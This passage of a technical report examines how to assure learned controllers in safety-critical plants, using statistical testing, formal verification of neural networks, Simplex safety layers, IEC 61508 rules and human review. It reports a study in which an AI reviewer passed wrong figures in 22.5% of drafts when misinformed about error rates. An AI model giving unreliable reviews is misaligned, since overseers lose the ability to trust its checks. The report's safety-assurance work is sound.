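The last result looks odd because the engineer now has more doubt about the new network than they had about the old one at the start. An engineer who has separate reasons to be 90% confident in the new network would do better to ignore the old results and run another 755,000 hours of tests.

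Comparing the two networks on the same recorded cases could help justify 99%, but only for conditions like those in the recordings. If developers retrain a network because it failed, they should not simply discard the failure. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work that found it more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. In their example with the equal-likelihood prior, one failure raises the total from 4,602 to 9,229 demands.

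A controller that keeps learning in service may never collect enough evidence. If 1,000 identical units receive the same new parameters every night, each version runs for 24,000 hours in total. Even with no failures, those hours support a claim of at most one failure in about 8,000 hours, which falls far short of SIL 1. If each unit learns separately, each version runs for only 24 hours.

### Can software have a failure rate?

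All these calculations treat software failures as random, although they are systematic. Butler and Finelli argue that because the inputs arrive unpredictably, the failures also occur unpredictably.

Daniels and Tudor think this reasoning fails for most software, because it stores data between runs. They describe a program that counts its runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows. A tester would become more confident with each of the 65,535 correct runs before the failure. They accept the statistics for simple interlocks that store nothing between runs. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, also does not assign software a failure rate.

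The statistics apply better to frozen networks than to much conventional software. The vessel's network has no memory if it calculates each answer only from the current readings. Ladkin and Littlewood would also accept a network that uses the last few minutes of temperatures, as long as it resets for each emergency. Daniels and Tudor's objection would apply to a network that carries information forward indefinitely.

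*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a frozen model's failure probability as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, this is the error rate that machine-learning engineers already estimate with test data.

Pai applies the definition to a camera system that warns pilots about "no entry" signs while they taxi. Under the safety analysis, the system may miss a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000. The system takes 12 images and reports a sign if its network finds the sign in at least six. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the system misses only about one sign in 20,000. The system can therefore meet a strict target even though its network is fairly inaccurate. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images would be enough to check the network's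 error rate with a suitable margin.

The assumption that misses are independent is again the weak point. If one sign in 1,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in all 12 images, the system fails five times as often as the target allows. Testing on individual images would hardly show this, so the developer should also test whole approaches to real signs.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on careful requirements, strict development and mathematical proof. They point out that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. The engineers behind that strong record could check each program against detailed written requirements. A learned controller has few such requirements, so the engineer who signs off on it has a greater need for statistical evidence.

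In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, takes a position between the two sides. Ashmore argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but probably not all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they never try. Among learned controllers, the frozen shutdown network is one case where measurement is worth trying.

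### Does AI need its own SIL?

Braband and Schäbe mention a 2019 proposal for a separate AI safety measure, λ_AI, which is similar to a failure rate. They criticise it for lacking a precise definition and would use the ordinary SIL instead. They also discuss a draft of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which calls for a safety case and specifies what developers should argue but not how.

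The case for a separate grade is that the existing SILs come with development methods meant for software written by programmers. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, says that current standards do not fully address problems specific to AI and calls for dedicated specifications. It reports that railways use neural networks to predict when equipment will need maintenance, but not to detect obstacles on the track, a task in which an error could kill people.

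This is a good argument for asking for different evidence at each SIL, but not for a different scale, because the worker beside the vessel needs the same protection whether a written rule or a network closes the valve. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that part of a safety function's reliability requirement applies to any software in it. They add that IEC 61508 does not require developers to show that the software meets its part, and that they know of very few who have.

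## What can mathematical proof establish about a learned controller?

A proof can show that a frozen network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Testing can't rule out all failures. After 5,990 simulated emergencies without a miss, the pressure vessel's network might still miss one in 2,000. A proof that the network closes the valve at every pressure reading above 14 bar would rule out a miss at any of those readings.

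A proof can establish only a property that someone has already written down, and it covers the network or a model of the plant rather than the plant itself.

### Proving a limit by hand

Neural networks consist of units called neurons. A common kind adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two such neurons:

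u = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The engineer wants to prove that u never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the range of each part separately. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs at most 1 and u is at most 2. This bound is too loose to prove or disprove the limit. u can never reach 2, because the first neuron outputs 1 only when x₂ is 0 and the second only when x₂ is 1. Interval arithmetic still gives a bound of 2 because it doesn't account for the neurons sharing their inputs.

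Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. Each neuron is either on, meaning its sum is positive, or off:

| First neuron | Second neuron | u | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Off | On | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 1, so the limit of 1.5 holds. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases. The vessel's network has 20 neurons and about a million on–off combinations, while a network with 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰.

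The best tools avoid most of this work by replacing each neuron with a straight line that its output never exceeds. When a neuron's sum z is between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1) ÷ 2. Using this for both neurons gives:

u ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) ÷ 2 + (x₁ + x₂) ÷ 2 = x₁ + 0.5

Since x₁ is at most 1, u is at most 1.5, which proves the limit without splitting into cases. The method works here because x₂ cancels out.

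If the limit were 1.2, the straight lines would not be enough and the tool would have to split the problem. Cutting the range of x₂ into five equal slices and using interval arithmetic on each would give a bound of exactly 1.2. Cutting the range of x₁ would not help, because the slice containing x₁ = 1 would still give a bound of 2. Good tools therefore choose carefully which input to cut, and split only where the quick bound is too loose to prove the limit. They stop when they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. A counterexample gives the engineer the exact readings that break the limit.

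### From the network to the plant

Limits on a network's output are not enough to show that a plant is safe, because each command changes the readings that follow. In the earlier reactor example, the temperature's drift from its target grows by 20% a minute if uncorrected. If the drift is x and the controller removes u, the drift a minute later is 1.2x − u. Suppose a tool proves that the network removes 22% to 28% of any drift up to 10°C in either direction. The drift a minute later is then 92% to 98% of the current one.

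Reachability analysis uses this result to follow all possible states at once. The tool starts with every state the plant might be in, calculates a set containing every state it could be in a minute later, and repeats. The plant is safe for the period covered if none of the sets includes a dangerous state. A reactor that starts within 5°C of its target will be within 4.9°C after one minute and 4.1°C after ten. For plants with several variables, tools usually have to replace each set with a larger one that has a simpler shape. Over many steps, the sets can grow until they include dangerous states that the plant could never reach.

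A Lyapunov function can show that the plant settles, however long it runs. It is a number calculated from the state, like the energy of a swinging pendulum. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. For the reactor, x² works because it falls by almost 4% or more each minute. The faulty controller described earlier, which removed only 19% of the drift, would make x² grow by 2% a minute. Its errors looked small on recorded data, but a tool checking the Lyapunov condition would find a counterexample. Engineers often exclude a small zone around the target from this check, because tiny errors in the network can keep the drift there from reaching exactly zero.

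A barrier certificate proves less, but may be enough to show safety. It is also a number calculated from the state. It must be zero or negative wherever the plant may start and positive in every dangerous state, and no step may take it from zero or below to above zero. The plant then never becomes dangerous, even if it never settles. If the reactor starts within 5°C of its target and becomes dangerous 20°C away from it, |x| − 10 works, since a drift of 10°C shrinks to at most 9.8°C. It still works with outside disturbances of up to 0.2°C a minute.

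For complicated plants, a suitable Lyapunov or barrier function is hard to find by hand. Engineers can train a second network to act as that function, then verify it together with the controller. Any method of finding the function is acceptable, as long as the function meets the conditions.

### What the tools can handle

ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, became the standard early test for these tools. The test uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each, which advise an aircraft whether to turn. One property the tools check is that a network does not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2026, tools in an annual competition had a limit of 116 seconds for each check, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural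 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Like the best tools of 2025, it combines straight-line bounds with splitting. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

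The competition's networks vary greatly in size:

| Subject | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | About 30 seconds |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | About 1.5 minutes |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | About 2 minutes |
| Power-flow predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 10 minutes |
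| Image recognition | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 20 minutes |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about the network. Some of the image-recognition checks change only one pixel of one picture, while the safety certificates must hold in every state within set bounds. Proofs about closed-loop control therefore still involve much smaller networks than proofs about single outputs.

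The power-flow networks predict how power stations should share demand. An added stage calculates how far each prediction would violate the grid's limits, such as the capacity of a line. The tool then tries to prove that the violation stays within a tolerance for every pattern of demand close to a given one. A grid operator could use this result, but would need a great many like it to cover a year. The benchmark's creators also acknowledge that their changes to demand do not exactly match physical laws.

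Proofs are harder for networks that process camera images. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained with a method meant to make them provably robust. One classified 85% of its test images correctly, but a tool could also prove for only 60% of the images that the answer would stay correct if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.8% of the full range. Another 14% of the checks timed out after 1,000 seconds.

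Even if the factory safety camera passed every such check, the proofs would cover only small changes to pictures the company already had. Nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that show a crouching person. Some researchers instead use a second network that generates images from a few numbers, such as the distance to an obstacle, and try to prove a property for every value of those numbers. The usefulness of such a proof depends on how realistic the generated images are.

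### What a proof leaves open

Even a correct proof may be about the wrong property. A network that always kept the vessel's valve closed would pass the 14-bar check but make the plant useless. So the engineer needs a second property, such as the valve staying open between 9 and 11 bar while the temperature is steady. Neither property covers a runaway reaction below 14 bar. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing the specification and the model becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the vessel example supports their point.

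The model of the plant may also be wrong. The reactor proof assumes the drift grows by 20% a minute. If a fresh catalyst raises this to 25%, a network that removes 22% lets the drift grow by 3% a minute, even though every step of the proof is correct. An engineer can instead prove the result for a range of growth rates, which here could include any rate below 22%. The drone benchmark replaces the drone's physics with a small network that approximates them, so proofs about the benchmark do not cover the approximation error.

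Proofs about a controller usually concern the sensor readings it receives rather than the real pressure or temperature. If the vessel's sensor reads 12 bar when the pressure is 15, the network can leave the valve open without violating the proven property. If the sensor is known to be accurate to within 0.3 bar, an engineer can allow for the error by proving that the valve closes at every reading above 13.7 bar, which covers every real pressure above 14 bar. This margin would not help if the sensor got stuck at 10 bar.

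Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computers that run the networks round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network, so the organisers fixed the software version and treated output differences of up to 0.0001 separately. These differences can be much larger if a manufacturer converts the network to 8-bit numbers to run it on a cheaper chip. The engineer should then verify the converted network, or prove a limit tight enough to allow for the rounding.

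Verification tools also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until they routinely do, a careful engineer would run at least two independently written tools.

### What a signatory could rely on

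A proof could be the main evidence that a small controller respects a clear limit. The vessel's network is far smaller than the collision-avoidance networks, so its engineer could prove to a licensed peer or an assessor that no reading above 14 bar leaves the valve open. The engineer would then need statistical evidence mainly for closures below 14 bar.

The engineer's records should identify the exact network file, the input range, the limits, any plant model, and the tool version. A change to the network or its operating conditions can make the proof irrelevant without anyone noticing.

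A proof could also help a Reliability Coordinator review the learned load-shedding scheme. When the valley uses 560 MW, the owner's specification requires the network to disconnect eight to ten blocks of customers. Current tools could probably verify a network for this job, and the proof would cover every combination of readings in the stated range, while functional tests cover only a few. The proof would not show that the network disconnects the right areas, so the reviewers would still need simulations.

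Proof has a large advantage over testing when a company retrains a neural network. Much of the earlier testing no longer counts as evidence for the new version, but the company can rerun the proof on the new parameters, perhaps overnight. If the new network fails, the counterexample shows where it fails before anyone installs it. A company could require a controller that learns every night to pass the proof before each update takes effect. This would be better evidence of the controller's limits than one day of operation per version, but it would not remove the duty to get each modified remedial action scheme approved.

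### Does cheap proof favour conventional code?

Engineers have been able to prove properties of conventional software for decades, but the work took experts years. AI has now greatly reduced the effort required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

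The properties came from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to try to crash it. Claude proved that 239 such test programs would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs assume a particular model of the processor and operating system, and that each program does one thing at a time. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

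Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read these proofs, because the core of the Rocq proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) explains that such a checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if an AI model makes things up while writing one. Kleppmann would rather have AI-written code with a checked proof than handwritten code. Most network verifiers do not yet offer this protection.

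Other groups have had similar results. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a widely used type of processor.

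A shutdown program could be proved never to crash and still have the wrong pressure limit. A stronger proof can show that a program does what its specification requires. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, follows its published specification. For the vessel's written rule, the specification could be a single sentence: close the valve whenever the pressure reading exceeds 14 bar.

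Proofs that are easy to produce therefore favour conventional code wherever somebody can write down the right behaviour. An AI system can write the rule and the proof, an engineer can read the rule, and an assessor can trace it to the requirement, as IEC 61508 expects. A neural network could meet the same requirement, but the assessor would have more to question and little reason to accept the extra work. AI could also write more elaborate conventional controllers than engineers would attempt by hand. For example, it could write a pump scheduler with thousands of rules and prove that the scheduler respects the tank's limits. Some jobs for which companies now want a neural network might then not need one.

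The advantage mostly disappears where nobody can write the specification. No engineer has a reliable written rule for recognising a crouching person in glare, and a proof cannot supply one. AI-written proofs could still help with the software around the network, for example by showing that the compiled program performs the calculation that the verification tool analysed. That would close much of the arithmetic gap. Vibecheck's second place also suggests that AI can speed up the development of tools for verifying networks.

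The vessel's owner could use both approaches. An AI system could write the 14-bar rule and prove it correct, while a network closes the valve earlier if it detects a runaway reaction. If the rule and the network run separately and either can close the valve, the network's mistakes can cause unnecessary shutdowns or a missed early warning, but they cannot stop the rule from acting at 14 bar.

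## Can a conventional safety layer make a learned controller acceptable?

A conventional safety layer can make a learned controller acceptable if the layer can measure the hazard, act in time and bring the system to a safe state without depending on the controller. The person signing off then needs detailed evidence mainly about the safety layer, which engineers can specify, prove and test in the usual ways. That person also needs to know how often the controller will force the safety layer to act, because even a good safety layer occasionally fails.

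### From the learned controller to the backup

Suppose a frozen neural network takes over ordinary pressure control of the vessel in the earlier examples. It adjusts an inlet valve to keep the gas at 10 bar. The vessel could burst above 16 bar. A safety layer might work like this:

1. The network reads the sensors and sets the inlet valve.
2. A separate monitor checks the pressure several times a second.
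3. If the pressure reaches 12 bar, the monitor disconnects the network, and a conventional controller takes over the inlet valve.
4. If the pressure still reaches 14 bar, the shutdown system closes a separate shutdown valve.

Steps 1 to 3 follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw (2008). *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. A safety instrumented system carries out Step 4. This is the usual name in process plants for the sensors, safety controller and valves that perform safety functions.

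In the traditional Simplex design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that can return control to the neural network and retrain it after a mistake. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that shutdown systems should not reset themselves without adequate justification, and plant operators should be similarly cautious about returning control to a network that has just let the pressure climb by 2 bar.

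Aviation engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The method works the same way when a neural network issues the commands instead of a human pilot.

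Some safety layers correct commands instead of switching controllers. For the vessel, such a filter could limit the pressure rise to 0.2 × (13 − pressure) bar per second. The network could then raise the pressure by up to 0.6 bar per second at 10 bar, by up to 0.2 at 12 bar and not at all at 13 bar. The limits on pump speed in the pumping station example are a simpler filter of the same kind.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller does not make the safety layer harder to verify, and that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the safety layer again. This is a large advantage for networks that companies retrain often. But Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with run-time assurance.

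### Where to set the boundary

The safety layer must act while it can still prevent the accident, which may be long before anything looks wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer brake in time.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres first. At that speed, the boundary therefore has to be at least 35 metres from the wall.

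For the vessel, the highest safe setting for the shutdown system is:

bursting pressure − (fastest rise × total delay) − sensor error

Suppose the pressure can rise by at most 0.8 bar a second, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.3 bar. The earlier specification allows two seconds for the whole response, including the sensor, the safety controller and the movement of the valve. The highest safe setting is then 16 − 1.6 − 0.3 = 14.1 bar, so 14 bar is just low enough. If the valve stiffens with age and the response takes three seconds, the highest safe setting falls to 13.3 bar.

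The figure for the fastest rise should come from the equipment, for example from how much gas can flow through a fully open inlet valve. It should not come from the network's training data, because the network might issue a command that those data don't include. If the figure is based on the equipment, the boundary holds for any network.

The boundary can still be wrong if the engineer has misunderstood the plant. If an unexpected reaction raises the pressure by 1.2 bar a second, the real pressure could be 14.3 bar when the sensor reads 14, and reach 16.7 bar by the time the valve closes. As with the reactor proof, engineers can allow for known uncertainty by calculating with a range of values, but this lowers the boundary and causes more unnecessary shutdowns.

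Systems with many variables need more elaborate calculations. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* describes two common methods. One solves a set of matrix inequalities to find a region from which the backup controller can always recover. The other uses reachability analysis. The paper's own approach repeats this analysis while the vehicle is moving, looking a short time ahead. This can let the learned controller operate closer to the limit when conditions allow, but the calculation time adds to the delay, and the engineer also has to verify the reachability software.

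### What the owner may claim for the network

The largest benefit of a separate safety layer under IEC 61508 is that the network may not count as a safety system at all. The standard's demanding software requirements then apply to the shutdown system but not to the network. IEC (1997), a late draft of the first edition, sets four conditions for this in clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1:

- Operating experience in a similar application, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database must support the dangerous failure rate that the company claims for the controller.
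- The claimed rate must not be lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.
- The company must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures and take them into account.
- The controller must be separate from the safety systems and independent of them.

Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces IEC's summary of the published rule, which contains the same conditions. HSE applies the same limit on the failure rate. The rule may have a different clause number in the 2010 edition, because *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) cites 7.5.2.4 of that edition for another provision.

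If a company cannot meet all four conditions, it must treat the controller as a safety system and give it a SIL. Doing this for a neural network would bring back the specification and traceability problems that the safety layer was supposed to avoid.

The condition on supporting data is the hardest for a new network to meet, because no industry database covers it. As calculated earlier, one unit would have to run for about 34 years without a dangerous failure to support a rate of one per 100,000 hours at 95% confidence. Three months without one would support a rate of only about one a month. A cautious company would therefore design its shutdown system for a network that causes frequent emergencies, even if it expects the network to do much better.

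The condition on foreseeable failures is easier to meet than it looks. The company can calculate the worst that any command could do, as with the pumping station, even though it can't list every reason why the network might issue a bad one.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is stricter than IEC 61508 on this point. The network would probably be at level C, where the company would still need methods to show that the network has the required safety properties.

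### How many accidents the shutdown system would let through

Leave out the vessel's relief valve for now, and suppose that the shutdown system fails once in 100 emergencies. One dangerous controller failure per 100,000 hours is 0.088 a year. Multiplying the two gives:

0.088 × 0.01 = 0.0009 accidents a year

That is about one accident in 1,140 years. If the pressure instead reaches the 14-bar limit once a month under the network's control, the same multiplication gives 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 accidents a year, or about one every eight years.

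But this method does not work for such frequent emergencies. The figure of one failure in 100 is an average that assumes yearly tests usually reveal hidden faults before an emergency occurs. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* limits the underlying formula to systems that act no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the plant tests them.

King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, explains the error. Accidents cannot happen more often than the shutdown system breaks down. With yearly tests, a system that fails once in 100 rare emergencies breaks down about 0.02 times a year. For a simple system without duplicate parts, King gives the accident rate as:

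H = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))

Here λ is how often the shutdown system breaks down, D is how often an emergency occurs, and T is the time between tests. With λ at 0.02 a year and T at one year, the results are:

| How often the network reaches 14 bar | Simple multiplication, accidents a year | King's formula, accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 11 years | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Once a year | 0.01 | 0.008 |
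| Once a month | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Once a week | 0.52 | 0.02 |

With monthly emergencies, the vessel would have an accident about once in 50 years. That is less often than once in eight years, but still 23 times as often as with a controller that fails once in 11 years. Almost every hidden fault in the shutdown system would cause an accident, because an emergency would usually occur before the next test.

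If the conventional controller that takes over at 12 bar stops the pressure rise nine times out of ten, the shutdown system has to act 1.2 times a year instead of 12. King's formula then gives 0.009 accidents a year, so the accident rate falls by only a little more than half.

King's formula also assumes that the shutdown system fails because its hardware breaks. If the hardware works but one in 100 of the emergencies caused by the network develops too quickly for the valve to close in time, accidents would rise in proportion to emergencies, and 0.12 a year would be the right answer. This is more of a concern with a learned controller, because it may create emergencies that nobody considered when setting the boundary. The engineer should check the calculation of the fastest rise at least as carefully as the hardware's reliability.

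Frequent emergencies can also force a company to buy better equipment. The vessel's actual shutdown hardware fails dangerously about once in 112 years. The relief valve fails one time in 100, so with monthly emergencies the vessel would burst about once in 11,000 years. The company's target was once in 100,000 years, so it would need shutdown hardware about nine times more reliable.

The required grade would still be SIL 2. However, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) note in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* that IEC 61511 also requires SIL 2 functions that act more than once a year to keep working after any single hardware fault. For the vessel, this would probably mean a second sensor, safety controller and valve. Testing more often is not always a practical alternative. In one of the paper's examples, a system that acts 20 times a year would need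 about 36 tests a year, and the tests would wear out the equipment.

Retraining the network could change these results without affecting the boundary. The shutdown system would still act at 14 bar, but the pressure might reach that level ten times as often under the new network. As an early warning, the company should count how often the pressure reaches 12 bar and return to the conventional controller if the count exceeds a preset limit.

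### When the safety layer depends on the controller

The accident calculation multiplies two failure rates, which is valid only if the network and the shutdown system fail independently. Under the 1997 draft of IEC 61508, safety measures that a company wants to treat as independent must use different methods and types of equipment. They must not share parts or power supplies whose failure could disable them all, and they must have separate operating, maintenance and test procedures. A company that can't meet all these requirements needs an analysis showing that the measures are independent enough.

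Suppose the network and the shutdown system share one pressure sensor, and it sticks at 9 bar. The network keeps adding gas to raise the reading to 10 bar, and the shutdown system doesn't act because the reading stays at 9. At the sensor failure rate from the earlier example, this would happen about once in 570 years, twice as often as the accidents calculated above (one in 1,140 years). The shared sensor would therefore cause more accidents than everything else combined.

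A shared computer network can create a similar dependence. If an attacker can reach both the learned controller and the shutdown system through the same connection, one attack could cause an emergency and disable the protection against it.

### When there is no safe "off"

Closing a valve makes the vessel safe, and the valve can stay closed for as long as necessary. HSE distinguishes passive actions like this from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which work only while their equipment keeps running. Active protection depends heavily on utilities like electricity, so the power supply becomes part of the safety system.

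An electricity grid has no state that operators can safely leave alone. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the output of power stations to match demand, and a monitor switches it off after a bad command. If the power stations stay at their last settings while demand rises by 10 MW a minute, the area is 50 MW short after five minutes. A conventional controller therefore has to take over immediately, with up-to-date readings, and be able to correct what the learned controller has already done. Aircraft have the same problem, which is why the F-16's system flies a recovery manoeuvre.

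A learned controller that cuts off customers is even harder to protect against. In the valley example, a backup that disconnects 200 MW protects the remaining line, but unnecessary disconnections also do harm. The owner needs one limit for when the scheme must act and another for how much it may disconnect. Those limits can prevent the worst outcomes, but they can't ensure the controller disconnects the right customers.

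### When only the network can detect the hazard

A pressure sensor measures the vessel's main hazard directly. For the factory safety camera, the hazard is a person close to the robot arm, and the system relies on the neural network to detect people. If the network misses a person, a monitor that relies on its output will not stop the robot.

The company could add a laser scanner that stops the robot whenever an object comes too close. The scanner would protect people without recognising them, but it would also stop the robot for a passing pallet. If the company bought the camera so that the robot could keep working near pallets, the scanner would remove most of the benefit. A conventional safety layer can't check the controller's distinction between people and pallets unless it can also tell them apart.

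*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex design to cover risks that testing and proof leave open, including uncertain perception and distribution shift. A monitor would let the learned controller operate the system only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. This works well for assumptions that a simple sensor can check, such as a temperature range. But the monitor would probably need machine learning itself to check whether an image resembles the training images. It would then be a learned safety function, and its developer would face all the difficulties described earlier.

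### What CISA and its partners advise

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

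The agencies say AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because it may be unreliable and can invent information. They do not rule out all learned control, and they note that some industrial controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) draws a similar line. This briefing comes from a group of equipment suppliers and other experts convened by the International Society of Automation, and is not the society's official position. It would bar generative AI from acting autonomously in high-consequence control systems but accept deterministic machine learning. Determinism is a weak test of safety, since a frozen network can give the same wrong answer every time. The briefing's account of older practice is more useful. Engineers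 found that the software in some critical control devices was too large to verify formally, so they put certain very high-impact devices inside a simple, logic-based device that they could test fully.

CISA recommends the main elements of a safety layer. It advises owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, make sure processes can revert to conventional automation or manual control, and add the ways AI can fail to their existing safety procedures. In *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, Wills similarly advises plants to define how they will return to safe operation when an AI system fails. CISA does not specify how reliable the fallback should be or how often an AI system may trigger it, so an engineer would still need calculations like those for the vessel.

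One of CISA's suggestions could weaken a safety layer. The agencies expect that, as operators gain experience, they can move from fixed software safety thresholds to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. This may reveal faults earlier, but an engineer can verify a fixed 14-bar limit much more easily than an anomaly detector. A plant should add anomaly detection to its fixed limits rather than replace them.

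CISA also advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, but warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The vessel's pressure could rise from 14 bar to bursting point in 2.5 seconds, so a person could not replace its shutdown system. Human approval is more practical for slower decisions, such as changing the target pressure, if the operator can recognise a bad recommendation.

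## Does human review catch the errors of a learned system?

Human reviewers catch many of a learned system's errors, but they also accept wrong advice that they would have rejected on their own. The share of errors they catch varies so much between tasks that an engineer can't assume a figure for a new control room. Licensing boards expect engineers to verify AI output, and NERC's rules require a certified operator at the desk, but neither specifies what share of errors a reviewer must catch. Anyone who wants to count human review as a safeguard should therefore measure how well it catches errors.

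### How checking turns into clicking

NERC's November 2024 white paper distinguishes three uses of AI in a control room. Active control is closed-loop. The other two are advisory. A co-pilot recommends actions for the operator to approve, while decision support provides information and the operator works out what to do.

In both advisory modes, operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output more than its accuracy justifies. An operator may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The Ohio operators made the second mistake in 2003, when their alarm software had silently failed.

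Operators can also lose situational awareness, their grasp of what the grid is doing. Someone who no longer works through the readings will struggle to take over when the AI fails. According to NERC, the two problems gradually reinforce each other. An operator new to the AI might compare every recommendation with the line flows, but after several hundred correct ones the comparison seems pointless, and the operator starts approving recommendations without checking them.

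Some of this drift is rational. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ at five minutes, a reviewer who spends 15 minutes has a 95% chance of finding the error. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time lost should stop checking when the AI's error rate falls below:

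κ ÷ (c − R)

Here c is the time lost later to a missed error, and R is the time needed to fix an error the reviewer finds. If c is 600 minutes and R is 10 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%. An AI that errs once in 200 recommendations is below that threshold, so approving everything it recommends would save time.

Review can fail when reviewers underestimate the error rate. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the AI reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it had the true rate.

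*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As a network makes fewer errors, its operators may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

### How often people follow wrong advice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates beside the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments it led an expert to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

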